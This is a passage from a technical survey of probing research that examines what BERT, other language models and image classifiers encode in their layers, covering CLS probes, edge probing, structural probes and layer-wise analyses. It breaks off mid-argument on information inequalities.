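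The CLS vector can preserve sentence length even when BERT's weights are random. Each layer updates this vector through attention, which takes weighted averages over all the tokens. If the model's weights are small and random, these averages count every token almost equally. BERT also adds a position vector to each token's word vector, and the average of the first n position vectors depends only on n. The CLS vector would then vary with length in a regular way that a probe can learn.

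### How much depends on the CLS token

BERT's best scores were higher than any that Conneau and colleagues had reported by 3.4 points on word swap and 2.5 points on clause order. BERT scored below their untrained BiLSTM-max encoder on three other tasks, with 69.8% against 88.8% on word content, 41.3% against 46.2% on tree depth, and 65.2% against 73.3% on odd word.

The odd-word comparison is probably misleading, because the LSTM's 73.3% seems to result from one experimental setup. BERT's 65.2% is higher than any score in the later comparison by Perone and colleagues.

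Before the first layer, the CLS token's vector is the same for every sentence, and only attention adds information about the other words. A low score at layer 1 may therefore mean that little information about a property has reached the CLS token, even if the word vectors already contain it. For the same reason, a score that rises from layer to layer doesn't necessarily show where BERT computes the property.

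Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Text Representation from BERT*, tested alternatives to CLS on the same ten tasks. They expressed each score as a percentage of the best result among all the models they tested, then averaged these percentages over layers.

| Task group | CLS vector | Average over tokens | Maximum over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 45.6 | 78.9 | 47.3 |
| Syntactic | 78.2 | 86.0 | 75.7 |
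| Semantic | 90.3 | 93.7 | 89.5 |

Averaging helped most on the surface tasks, so using the CLS token probably explains much of BERT's low score on word content. It explains less of the odd-word result, because the semantic tasks gained only 3.4 points as a group. Max-pooling, which had worked well for LSTMs, gave no consistent advantage over CLS.

A comparison of three models supports this explanation. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, probed BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on word swap, clause order and odd word. Averaged vectors generally gave better results than the first token's vector, especially for RoBERTa, whose training does not include a task about whole sentences. On clause order, RoBERTa's first token did much worse than those of the other two models, but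 its averaged vectors did best of all. The information was in the word vectors but had not reached the first token in a form that a linear probe could extract.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the methods vary. Conneau and colleagues reported results from multi-layer probes, Mosbach and colleagues used logistic regression, and Jawahar and colleagues searched over a range of probe settings. The models also differ in vector size, training text and tokenization. Differences between layers of the same model are more reliable, although they still depend on which token or average represents the sentence.

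### Agreement with attractors between subject and verb

Jawahar and colleagues also used the subject–verb agreement sentences of Linzen and colleagues. They hid the verb and trained a probe at each layer to predict, from the vector at the verb's position, whether it was singular or plural. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, had already given BERT such sentences with the verb hidden and checked whether it scored the correct verb form higher than the incorrect one. The last column shows Goldberg's results. All figures are percentages.

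| Attractors | Probe, layer 1 | Probe, layer 7 | Probe, layer 8 | Probe, layer 9 | Probe, layer 12 | BERT's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 | – |
| 1 | 40.4 | 72.4 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 62.8 | 97 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 51.1 | 97 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 43.5 | 48.9 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 96 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 41.1 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 46.4 | 97 |

Jawahar and colleagues inferred that BERT needs its deeper layers to handle long-distance subject-verb agreement, especially across attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number. Probe accuracy rises by only 0.2 points from layer 7 to layer 8 when there are no attractors, and by 3 to 6 points when there are. But with three or four attractors, the best probe reaches only about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

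BERT's output is almost always right on these sentences, and the model computes it from the layer-12 vector at the hidden verb. That vector must therefore contain the correct number, even though the probe predicted it from the same vector with only 46% accuracy. Goldberg left out sentences with "is" or "are" and some rarer verbs, but this can hardly explain a gap of 50 points. A more likely cause is the probe's training data. Most natural sentences have no attractor, so a probe can do well in training by relying on the nearest noun. The scores near 20% at layer 1 fit that explanation. The results are therefore better evidence of what this probe learned than of which layers BERT needs.

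Goldberg's figures also have limits. BERT reads the words on both sides of the verb, while the earlier LSTMs read only those before it. On the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, BERT-base chose the right form in 83% of 383 pairs. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) tested such sentences with more tightly controlled structures and found that attractors do affect BERT when the words don't form familiar or meaningful combinations.

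### Testing for tree structure

Probes predict one property at a time. Jawahar and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the whole CLS vector, to find out how BERT combines the words of a sentence. They used a tensor product decomposition network, which represents a sentence as a sum over its words:

v ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + f_n ⊗ r_n) + b.

Here fᵢ is a vector for the i-th word and rᵢ is a vector for its role in the sentence. The product fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ contains every entry of fᵢ multiplied by every entry of rᵢ, and W and b turn the sum of these products into a vector the same size as BERT's. The word vectors come from BERT's input layer, while the role vectors, W and b are learned during training.

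The researchers varied the definition of a word's role. It could be the word's position counted from the left, from the right or from both ends, or its path in a grammatical tree, such as "right branch of the left branch". In the bag-of-words scheme, all words have the same role. A scheme that allows a closer reconstruction is presumably more like the one BERT uses. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over five runs.

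| Role scheme | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.0005 | 0.0034 | 0.0179 | 0.0428 | 0.0305 |
| Right to left | 0.0004 | 0.0032 | 0.0203 | 0.0486 | 0.0339 |
| Both directions | 0.0025 | 0.0053 | 0.0201 | 0.0453 | 0.0334 |
| Bag of words | 0.0006 | 0.0039 | 0.0221 | 0.0507 | 0.0348 |
| Grammatical tree | 0.0005 | 0.0037 | 0.0155 | 0.0363 | 0.0278 |
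| Random tree | 0.0005 | 0.0038 | 0.0214 | 0.0486 | 0.0340 |

The grammatical tree gave the lowest error at layers 5 to 12, so Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT implicitly uses a tree-based scheme. Rogers and colleagues point out that the differences are very small. The tree's error is 5% to 15% lower than that of simple left-to-right order, depending on the layer. At layer 12, even the bag of words has an error only 25% higher than the tree's.

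The random trees, which serve as a control, do no better than right-to-left order at the top layers, so the advantage comes from the particular sentence's grammatical structure and not just from having tree-shaped roles. This is reasonable evidence that the upper CLS vectors reflect some grammatical grouping. It doesn't establish that BERT builds its vectors by combining phrases, since a vector can correlate with a tree without the network having computed one.

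Jawahar and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments. In the first, they represented 3,000 phrases by the vectors of their first and last words and grouped them automatically into ten clusters. The clusters matched the phrase types best at layer 1, with a score of 0.38 where 1 is a perfect match, and the score fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 from layer 7 upwards. Basic phrase types are therefore most prominent in the lowest layers, although a trained probe might still find them higher up. In the second experiment, they extracted a plausible grammatical tree for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" from one attention head, a single unit of the attention process. They did this for only one sentence and supplied the main verb as the root.

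### Sixty-eight features of a sentence

In *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) divided sentence structure much more finely. For each of 23,943 grammatically annotated English sentences, they calculated 68 features, such as the share of words that are pronouns, the depth of the grammatical tree and the average length of chains of subordinate clauses. They used linear regression to predict each feature from the CLS vector at each of BERT's 12 layers, and scored the predictions by their Spearman correlation with the actual values.

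Many of these features vary with sentence length, so Miaschi and colleagues also measured how well length alone correlated with them. Averaged over all features and layers, BERT scored 0.69 and length 0.38. The gap was wide for vocabulary features, such as how often words repeat, where BERT scored 0.78 and length 0.23. It was narrow for overall tree structure, where BERT also scored 0.78 but length scored 0.70. A high score for tree structure is therefore weak evidence that the CLS vector encodes much about the tree beyond its size.

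Scores for sentence length, word length and parts of speech began to fall by the third layer. Features of subject and object order, subordinate clauses and the structure around verbs became easier to predict in the middle layers. This pattern partly agrees with Jawahar and colleagues' findings. But when Miaschi and colleagues grouped the features by how their scores changed across layers, the groups did not match the usual linguistic levels. One group contained sentence length, the share of determiners, tree depth and the share of subjects. Sentence length and word length also behaved quite differently from each other, though both are surface features.

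### What fine-tuning changes

Researchers usually adapt BERT to a practical task by fine-tuning it, which means training all its weights further on labelled examples. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT either to judge whether sentences are acceptable English or to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then repeated the probing tasks. The table shows the average change in accuracy at layers 7 to 12, in percentage points.

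| Probing task | Acceptability, CLS | Acceptability, averaged vectors | Reviews, CLS | Reviews, averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swap | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| Clause order | +1.90 | +0.29 | −1.15 | −0.85 |
| Odd word | +0.26 | −0.29 | −1.28 | −1.09 |

Changes in the lower half were about one point or less. Most of the gain on word swap disappeared with averaged vectors, even though judging acceptability requires attention to word order. The improved CLS vector was also rarely better than an average over the original model's tokens. Mosbach and colleagues then found that in RoBERTa, the first token's attention spread over more words in the last three layers after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore have moved existing information into this token instead of teaching the model more grammar.

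The losses after training on film reviews appeared with both kinds of vector, so they reflect a broader change. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the information was gone or just no longer readable by a linear probe. Ma and colleagues found that probing scores and practical usefulness can move in opposite directions. When they fine-tuned BERT on natural language inference, its relative score on sentence similarity rose from 82.2 to 97.6, while its score on syntactic probing tasks fell from 89.5 to 85.9.

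Miaschi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a task where grammar should help: telling whether an English sentence was written by an Italian speaker or a speaker of another language. They repeated this for ten other languages. Probing scores fell after fine-tuning, mostly at the higher layers, and fell most for languages close to Italian, which were also the hardest to distinguish from it. At the last layer, the correlation for variety of word forms fell by 0.06 to 0.20, depending on the language. Yet the probes predicted most features more accurately for sentences that BERT classified correctly than for those it misclassified, even though the correctly classified sentences were longer. This suggests a link between encoded information and performance, but some sentences may be easier for both the probe and the classifier.

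Probing scores can also predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) probed 12 layers with seven of the ten sentence tasks, giving 84 scores per model. Using only three of these scores, they predicted performance on six practical tasks with errors 42% to 81% smaller than those of predictions from random numbers. The most informative layers were not those with the highest probing accuracy. The tree depth score at layer 1, for instance, was informative for all six tasks.

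The size of this effect is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues used 25 models, but 20 of them were versions of the other five that they had damaged by training on scrambled text. Such damage can lower both kinds of score at once. Three scores can also be chosen from 84 in 95,284 ways, so some combinations will fit 25 models well by chance.

### Sentence information in newer models

Later work has confirmed that the last layer is often not the best source of a sentence vector. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared BERT with next-word predictors, including Pythia and Llama 3, and with Mamba, a newer recurrent design. They tested every layer on 32 practical tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the last. The average advantage was between 2 and 16 points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

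To explain this, Skean and colleagues measured how widely the vectors of a text's tokens spread over different directions:

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the i-th main direction. If all the vectors point the same way, S is 0, and if they spread evenly over k directions, S is ln k. In Pythia, S dropped sharply in the middle layers, which the researchers interpret as the model discarding irrelevant detail. They attribute the drop to next-word training, because an image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture showed it too, while four other image models did not. But this can't fully explain why middle layers work better, since BERT showed little such compression and its intermediate layers still beat its last one.

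These practical tasks do not separate syntax from meaning. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested that distinction in six Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. They copied 50,000 sentences from news and books and damaged the copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the last token's vector, the only one that can reflect the whole sentence in a model that processes text from left to right. The probe usually worked best on a middle layer, such as layer 18 of 42 in the larger Gemma model.

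Wang and colleagues then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had designed, which guards against a probe that only detects one kind of artificial damage. In pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", the probe on the larger Gemma model scored the grammatical sentence higher 88% of the time. The model's own probabilities, averaged per word, were higher for the grammatical sentence 75% of the time. However, the probabilities did better than the probe on sentences with omitted words, such as elliptical constructions.

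But the probabilities did better than the probe on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A probe trained only on English also usually beat the probabilities in six other languages, including Russian and Chinese, so it is unlikely to have relied mainly on familiar English word combinations. The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the probabilities (0.09 to 0.47), so the middle layers contain information about grammaticality that sentence probability does not fully reflect.

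## Recovering grammatical structure from BERT's word vectors

The tense and number tasks showed that a probe on a sentence vector can often give the right answer without information about which word is the subject or the main verb. Researchers can give a probe only the vectors of particular words to test what BERT's vectors encode about those words and their place in the sentence.

### Edge probing

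In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) designed a common format for such tests, called edge probing. Each example consists of one or two spans (stretches of text) and a label. In "I eat strawberry ice cream", for instance, the spans could be "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and the label would mark the second as the thing eaten. The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it gets about the rest of the sentence must come from those vectors.

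A span can contain any number of tokens, so the probe first turns each span into one vector of fixed size:

r = α₁Ae₁ + α₂Ae₂ + … + α_m Ae_m.

Here e₁ to e_m are the vectors of the span's tokens, A is a learned matrix, and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. The probe computes these weights from the vectors, so it can learn to give more weight to "cream" than to "strawberry". It then joins the two span vectors and passes them to a multi-layer perceptron, which gives each possible label its own probability. The score, F1, has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

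For comparison, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on the vectors that enter the network's first layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. The table shows the scores of ELMo and BERT-large with and without context.

| Task and example | ELMo, no context | ELMo | BERT-large, no context | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech ("brand" is a noun) | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
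| Phrase type ("is a global brand" is a verb phrase) | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Grammatical link (one word is the subject of another) | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entity type ("Disney" is an organisation) | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Core semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 73.6 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Other semantic roles (such as purpose or cause) | 75.4 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
| Coreference ("Disney" and "it" are the same thing) | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
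| Role properties (whether a participant is aware of the event) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Ambiguous pronouns (whether "they" are the characters or the audiences) | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Relations (pressure caused a burst) | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps much more with syntax than with meaning. ELMo's results fit this well. Context adds about 14 points on grammatical links and 15 on phrase types, but fewer than 5 on role properties and nothing on ambiguous pronouns. Among semantic roles, the core ones, which depend closely on syntax, gain twice as much as the others. The contrast is weaker for BERT-large, which the researchers added in a later version of the paper. It gains 15.7 points on coreference, slightly more than on grammatical links.

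The relations task is a less clear exception than its gains of 22 points or more suggest, because many of its examples contain an obvious keyword such as "caused". When the researchers gave the context-free probe the set of words that occurred in the sentence, it closed more than 70% of its gap to ELMo.

They also checked how much of ELMo's advantage came from nearby words. A small convolutional layer that combined each word's input vector with those of the words on either side closed 72% of the gap between no context and full ELMo. A wider version that used two words on each side closed 79% and matched ELMo on phrase types. Most of the grammatical information these probes found was therefore local, a possibility that Blevins and colleagues' phrase-label experiments had left open. Long-range information mattered more for coreference and role properties. It also mattered for grammatical links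 between distant words, where the convolutional versions lost accuracy quickly while ELMo lost only 7 points over eight intervening positions.

An ELMo with random weights above its input layer also beat the context-free probe, but training accounted for over 70% of the full model's gain.

### Giving each task an average layer

Traditional language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, another built a grammatical tree, and later ones identified names, semantic roles and coreference. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used eight edge-probing tasks to test whether information appears in BERT's layers in the same order.

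In one method, the probe receives a mixture of all the layers. The vector for token i is

h_i = γ(s₀h_i(0) + s₁h_i(1) + … + s_L h_i(L)),

where h_i(ℓ) is the token's vector at layer ℓ, layer 0 is the input and γ is a learned scale. The mixing weights s₀ to s_L are positive and add up to 1, and the probe learns them separately for each task. Their centre of gravity, 0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + … + L·s_L, gives the average layer that the probe draws on.

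The other method, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The first receives only layer 0, the next a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. If F(ℓ) is the score with layers 0 to ℓ, then layer ℓ adds Δ(ℓ) = F(ℓ) − F(ℓ−1). The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

(1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + L·Δ(L)) / (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L)).

Suppose a network has three layers and the scores are 80 at layer 0, then 90, 94 and 95 at layers 1, 2 and 3. The gains are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1)/15 = 1.4. Examples that the probe already gets right at layer 0 do not affect the result.

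In BERT-large, parts of speech came first, followed by phrase types, grammatical links, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base gave the same general order. The two methods pointed to different layers, however. Most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the largest mixing weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts that solve easy examples, and suggest that harder ones need the higher layers.

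### Sentences that break the order

The researchers also followed the probes' predictions for single sentences through the layers of BERT-base. They chose sentences with ambiguous words because most predictions were uninteresting. For example, 89% of part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer 0.

In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place and later as an organisation, the sports team. The poster for *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* shows that this label changed between layers 3 and 7. The probes had settled on the semantic role of "toronto", as the one being "smoked", by layer 2 or 3, so the role came before the entity type, the reverse of their order in the classical pipeline.

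In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", "china today" is a television network, but the probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. The part of speech changed at layers 3 to 5, the entity type changed at layers 4 and 5, and the probes began to favour the role of agent at layers 6 to 9. The corrections followed roughly the pipeline order, so the example mainly shows early guesses changing with more context.

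Tenney and colleagues describe such changes in prediction between layers as the model revising its decisions. But a separately trained probe makes the prediction at each layer, so a change may also reflect differences between probes. And a few chosen sentences can't show how often the order fails to hold.

### Whether the order survives another measure

Niu, Lu and Penn tested the claim statistically in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (0.319, which could easily be due to chance).

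Tasks with flat profiles may explain the difference. For relations and role properties, the mixing weights were nearly equal across layers 0 to 24, which puts the centre of gravity near 12, the middle of the network. In cumulative scoring, equal gains at every layer would give an expected layer of 12.5, later than for tasks that gain mostly in the first few layers. A high expected layer can therefore mean that a probe improves gradually, rather than that the information first appears high in the network.

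Niu and colleagues similarly argue that the average means little for the three most semantic tasks, because no particular group of layers accounts for the scores on those tasks. They also note that the largest gain came within the first four layers for every task, and at the first layer for six of the eight. In their view, the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

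Another problem is that scores sometimes fell when a probe received an extra layer, although this only added to the information it could use. Tenney and colleagues had noticed this too and attributed it to overfitting. The gains Δ(ℓ) therefore partly measure how well the probe generalises.

Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns separate weights for each sentence, token and layer, and applied it to the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues. The surface tasks drew on lower layers, but the syntactic and semantic tasks hardly differed in the layers they drew on, much as in Jawahar and colleagues' results for the CLS vector. On the word-swap task, the most heavily weighted layer varied between sentences, and how much it varied depended on the random seed used in training. The expected-layer order is a real regularity in how quickly the probes improve, but it is much weaker evidence that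 BERT processes language in separate stages.

### Semantic roles under three labelling schemes

The labels can also affect which layers a probe uses. Linguists have several competing schemes for semantic roles, and *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compared three of them on the same English and German sentences. PropBank has a few numbered roles, VerbNet has about 30 general ones such as "agent" and "instrument", and FrameNet has many specific ones such as "buyer" and "seller". The English data used 5, 23 and 189 of these labels, respectively.

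They used a multilingual version of BERT and a simpler probe without a hidden layer, and gave the verb and the participant separate mixing weights. For the participant, the probes for all three schemes drew mostly on the layers useful for predicting grammatical links. For the English verb, the PropBank probe drew on those layers too, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes drew more on lower layers, where probes could identify the word itself. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet group verbs by meaning before assigning roles, while PropBank's main roles do not depend on such groups.

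The results for German PropBank were more like those for VerbNet and FrameNet. Its labels came from a corpus that annotators had first labelled with FrameNet, so the PropBank labels probably retained some of FrameNet's grouping of verbs. The layer a probe uses most can therefore depend on how its dataset was made.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych still found the broader order in both languages, with basic word-level tasks drawing on early layers and natural language inference on deeper ones. But a statement such as "semantic roles are at layer 9" would need to specify the scheme, the language and whether the vector belongs to the verb or to a participant.

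### A tree measured by distances

In edge probing, researchers choose which words the probe compares. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, instead tested whether the vectors contain enough information to recover the whole tree. They used dependency trees, in which every word except the root is linked to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the method, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" is one link from "was", while "store", the word right before "was", is four links away.

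The structural probe is a single matrix B, which the researchers train so that

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

for every pair of words i and j, where d(i, j) is their distance in the tree. Training reduces the absolute difference between the two sides, summed over all pairs and divided by the square of the sentence's length. The same B has to work for every sentence. To turn the predicted distances into a tree, a program links the closest words first and skips any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The result is a minimum spanning tree.

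Take "Dogs often chase cats", in which the other three words all depend on "chase". Suppose the activations are (2, 0, 5) for "dogs", (0, 1, −3) for "often", (0, 0, 1) for "chase" and (−2, 0, 5) for "cats". Let B halve the first number, keep the second and drop the third:

B = [0.5 0 0; 0 1 0].

The four words then move to (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, 0).

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
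|---|---|---|---|
| dogs – chase | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| often – chase | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| chase – cats | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| dogs – often | 2 | 69 | 2 |
| often – cats | 2 | 69 | 2 |
| dogs – cats | 2 | 16 | 4 |

Before the transformation, the closest pair is "dogs" and "cats", which have no direct link. The third number, which here separates nouns from other words, has the most effect on the distances. After B removes it, the three closest pairs are the three linked pairs, so the spanning tree is correct. Linking each word to the next would get two of the three links right.

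Only the squared distance between "dogs" and "cats" is still wrong, at 4 instead of 2. Adding a third dimension would fix this, if "cats" moved to (0, 0, 1) and the other words had a third coordinate of 0. In general, squared distances can fit any tree exactly if every link has its own direction at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links on the path between them. Ordinary distances could not fit even this small tree. The three outer words would all have to be at distance 1 from "chase" and 2 from one another, so each would have to be directly opposite both of the others, which is impossible.

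Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to make ‖Bh_i‖² match each word's depth, its number of links from the root. In each linked pair, the deeper word depends on the other.

### BERT's trees against the baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested both probes on newspaper sentences with annotated trees. The first score in the table is the percentage of links that the predicted tree gets right, regardless of direction. The second is the percentage of sentences in which the depth probe correctly identifies the root.

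| Vectors or rule | Links recovered | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| Link each word to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's input vectors, no context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Input vectors averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Untrained LSTM over ELMo's input vectors | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

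BERT-large recovers 22.7 points more links than the best baseline. The untrained LSTM's trees were mostly simple variations on linking neighbouring words, so the probe can't build good trees from just any vectors that combine words and context. But an untrained BERT would have been a closer comparison than an untrained LSTM.

The probe also needed only a small part of the space. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but letting B produce more than 64 or 128 did not improve results. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020), probes trained on random trees fitted them very weakly even on the training data, which suggests that probes do not succeed by memorising trees. The probe is not a complete parser. In an agreement example with several attractors, it kept the subject and verb close together but linked "the" to a verb, which no parser would do.

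As with semantic roles, the results depend on the linguistic scheme. Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme for many languages, links "ran" to "store" in "ran to the store", while an alternative, SUD, links "ran" to "to" and "to" to "store". According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), structural probes on BERT and ELMo matched Universal Dependencies better than SUD in most languages. Hewitt and Manning had partly anticipated this problem and chose to predict distances between words rather than each word's head, so that a vector space could differ from the annotators on a few such decisions and still have roughly the same overall tree.

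### Nonsense words

A probe might recover links between words from their meaning instead of from grammar. "Dogs" and "chase" often belong together, so a probe could place them close together without much information about the sentence they appear in. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which are grammatical but contain invented words. Structural probes did worse on these sentences than on ordinary English.

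The drop suggests that part of BERT's usual score comes from links that the probe infers from familiar words. It doesn't show exactly how many, because invented words are also harder for BERT itself. They break into unusual word pieces, and BERT may recognise their part of speech less reliably. BERT-base also chose the right verb form in most of Gulordava and colleagues' nonsense sentences, which contain only real words, so its grasp of grammar doesn't depend entirely on sentences having a plausible meaning.

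### Parse trees in later models

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, repeated the structural probe on five models, with B limited to 64 dimensions. They added a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. In the table, layer numbers refer to attention blocks.

| Model | Best layer | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|
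| BERT-base | 8 of 12 | 81.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 9 of 12 | 78.8% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 8 of 28 | 78.3% |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 12 | 77.6% |
| ModernBERT-base | 15 of 22 | 76.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on shuffled words | 9 of 12 | 9.3% |

The basic result holds across quite different designs, including next-word predictors, but newer and larger models do not score higher. GPT-J has more than 50 times as many weights as BERT-base, but it processes text only from left to right, which may make some links harder to recover. None of these models is close to the size of the leading systems of 2026, and the researchers trained only one probe at each point in each network.

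They also scored each type of link separately. Probes did best on set phrases and auxiliary verbs, and worst on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Links to such clauses are nearly as common in the training data as links to passive auxiliaries, so frequency doesn't explain the difference. The distance between the linked words matters much more, with accuracy falling steeply over the first few intervening words and then levelling off.

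The variety of the head words, the words that others depend on, also matters. Vigneaux and colleagues measured it with

H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂(Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y)),

where p(x) is how often word x is the head in a given type of link and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. If all the heads are nearly identical in meaning, H is close to 0. If none resemble each other, H is the ordinary entropy, which is 3 bits for eight equally common heads. Together with the average distance and its spread, this measure explained 74% of the variation between link types in BERT-base. Links with more varied heads were harder to recover in all five models.

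Vigneaux and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent grammar. The finding fits the result with invented words, which also suggests that recovery depends partly on vocabulary. But the limit may also come from the probe, which has to use the same linear transformation for every kind of head. The effects of distance and variety disappeared or reversed in the model trained on shuffled words, so the annotated trees alone don't explain them.

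### Small phrases before whole clauses

In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) combined the structural probe with the expected layer from the pipeline study. They asked whether BERT's layers first form small phrases, such as "a major stir", or the main structure of the clause, which consists of the links between the main verb and the words that depend directly on it. They parsed Wikipedia sentences automatically and kept 50,000 that had a single clause. For each kind of structure, they measured how much the share of recovered links rose as they gave the probe more layers.

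In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the main clause structure had a later expected layer than the phrases inside it for all four sentence patterns tested. GPT-2 showed no such order, and its expected layers for phrases and clauses were close together. An order found in BERT therefore doesn't necessarily hold in a model that predicts the next word. The expected layer is the same average that Niu and colleagues criticised, although comparing links within one type of tree avoids some of the problems of comparing tasks with different labels and scores.

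Someya and colleagues then looked at sentences with a noun between subject and verb, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". When the model preferred the wrong verb form, the main clause structure tended to form too early in BERT-base and too late in BERT-large. They suggest that a certain range of layers is best for combining phrases into a clause. The evidence for this is thin, because the two models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 examples each and showed opposite patterns.

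## Finding visual concepts in the layers and units of image classifiers

Alain and Bengio began with a simpler case than the BERT probes, which predicted grammatical labels that played no part in BERT's training. They trained linear probes on image classifiers to predict the same classes as the classifier itself, such as the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A classifier's last layer is linear, so training directly rewards linearly separable classes only at that layer, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

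### Probe error at each layer

ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. Researchers had wondered whether successive blocks refine one representation or change it more fundamentally. Alain and Bengio placed a probe after every block and pooled each filter's responses over all positions, so each probe received one number per filter. The table gives the probes' error on held-out images, in per cent.

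| Filters per block | Error after each block, in order |
|---|---|
| 256 | 94, 89, 88 |
| 512 | 87, 82, 79, 76 |
| 1,024 | 77, 69, 67, 62, 57, 51 |
| 2,048 | 41, 39, 31 |

The error falls at every block except one, where it rises by a point. Later blocks have more filters, so their probes receive more numbers, which could itself lower the error. But of the 63-point drop from the first block to the last, 53 points come from steps between blocks with the same number of filters.

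Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, has a few million activations in each of its first layers, and a single probe on all of them would take up gigabytes. So Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 activations chosen at random. After about two weeks of training, the probes' error again fell almost steadily with depth. This comparison between layers is rougher, because the sample covers a quarter of a layer with 4,000 activations but only about 0.2% of one with 426,320.

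Some of the benefit of depth doesn't require training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that still had random weights. The biggest drop came at the first ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

Alain and Bengio also built a deliberately flawed digit classifier with 128 layers of 128 units, too deep to train normally. They added a connection that carried the input past the first half of the network, which allowed the network to learn. After 2,000 training batches, they found no useful signal when they probed the bypassed half, although its weights were not zero. They could not have detected this problem from the training loss alone.

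### How classes become easier to separate without new information

A later layer receives the image only through the layers before it. If T is the class, h₁ an earlier layer and h₂ a later layer computed from it, then

I(T; h₂) ≤ I(T; h₁).

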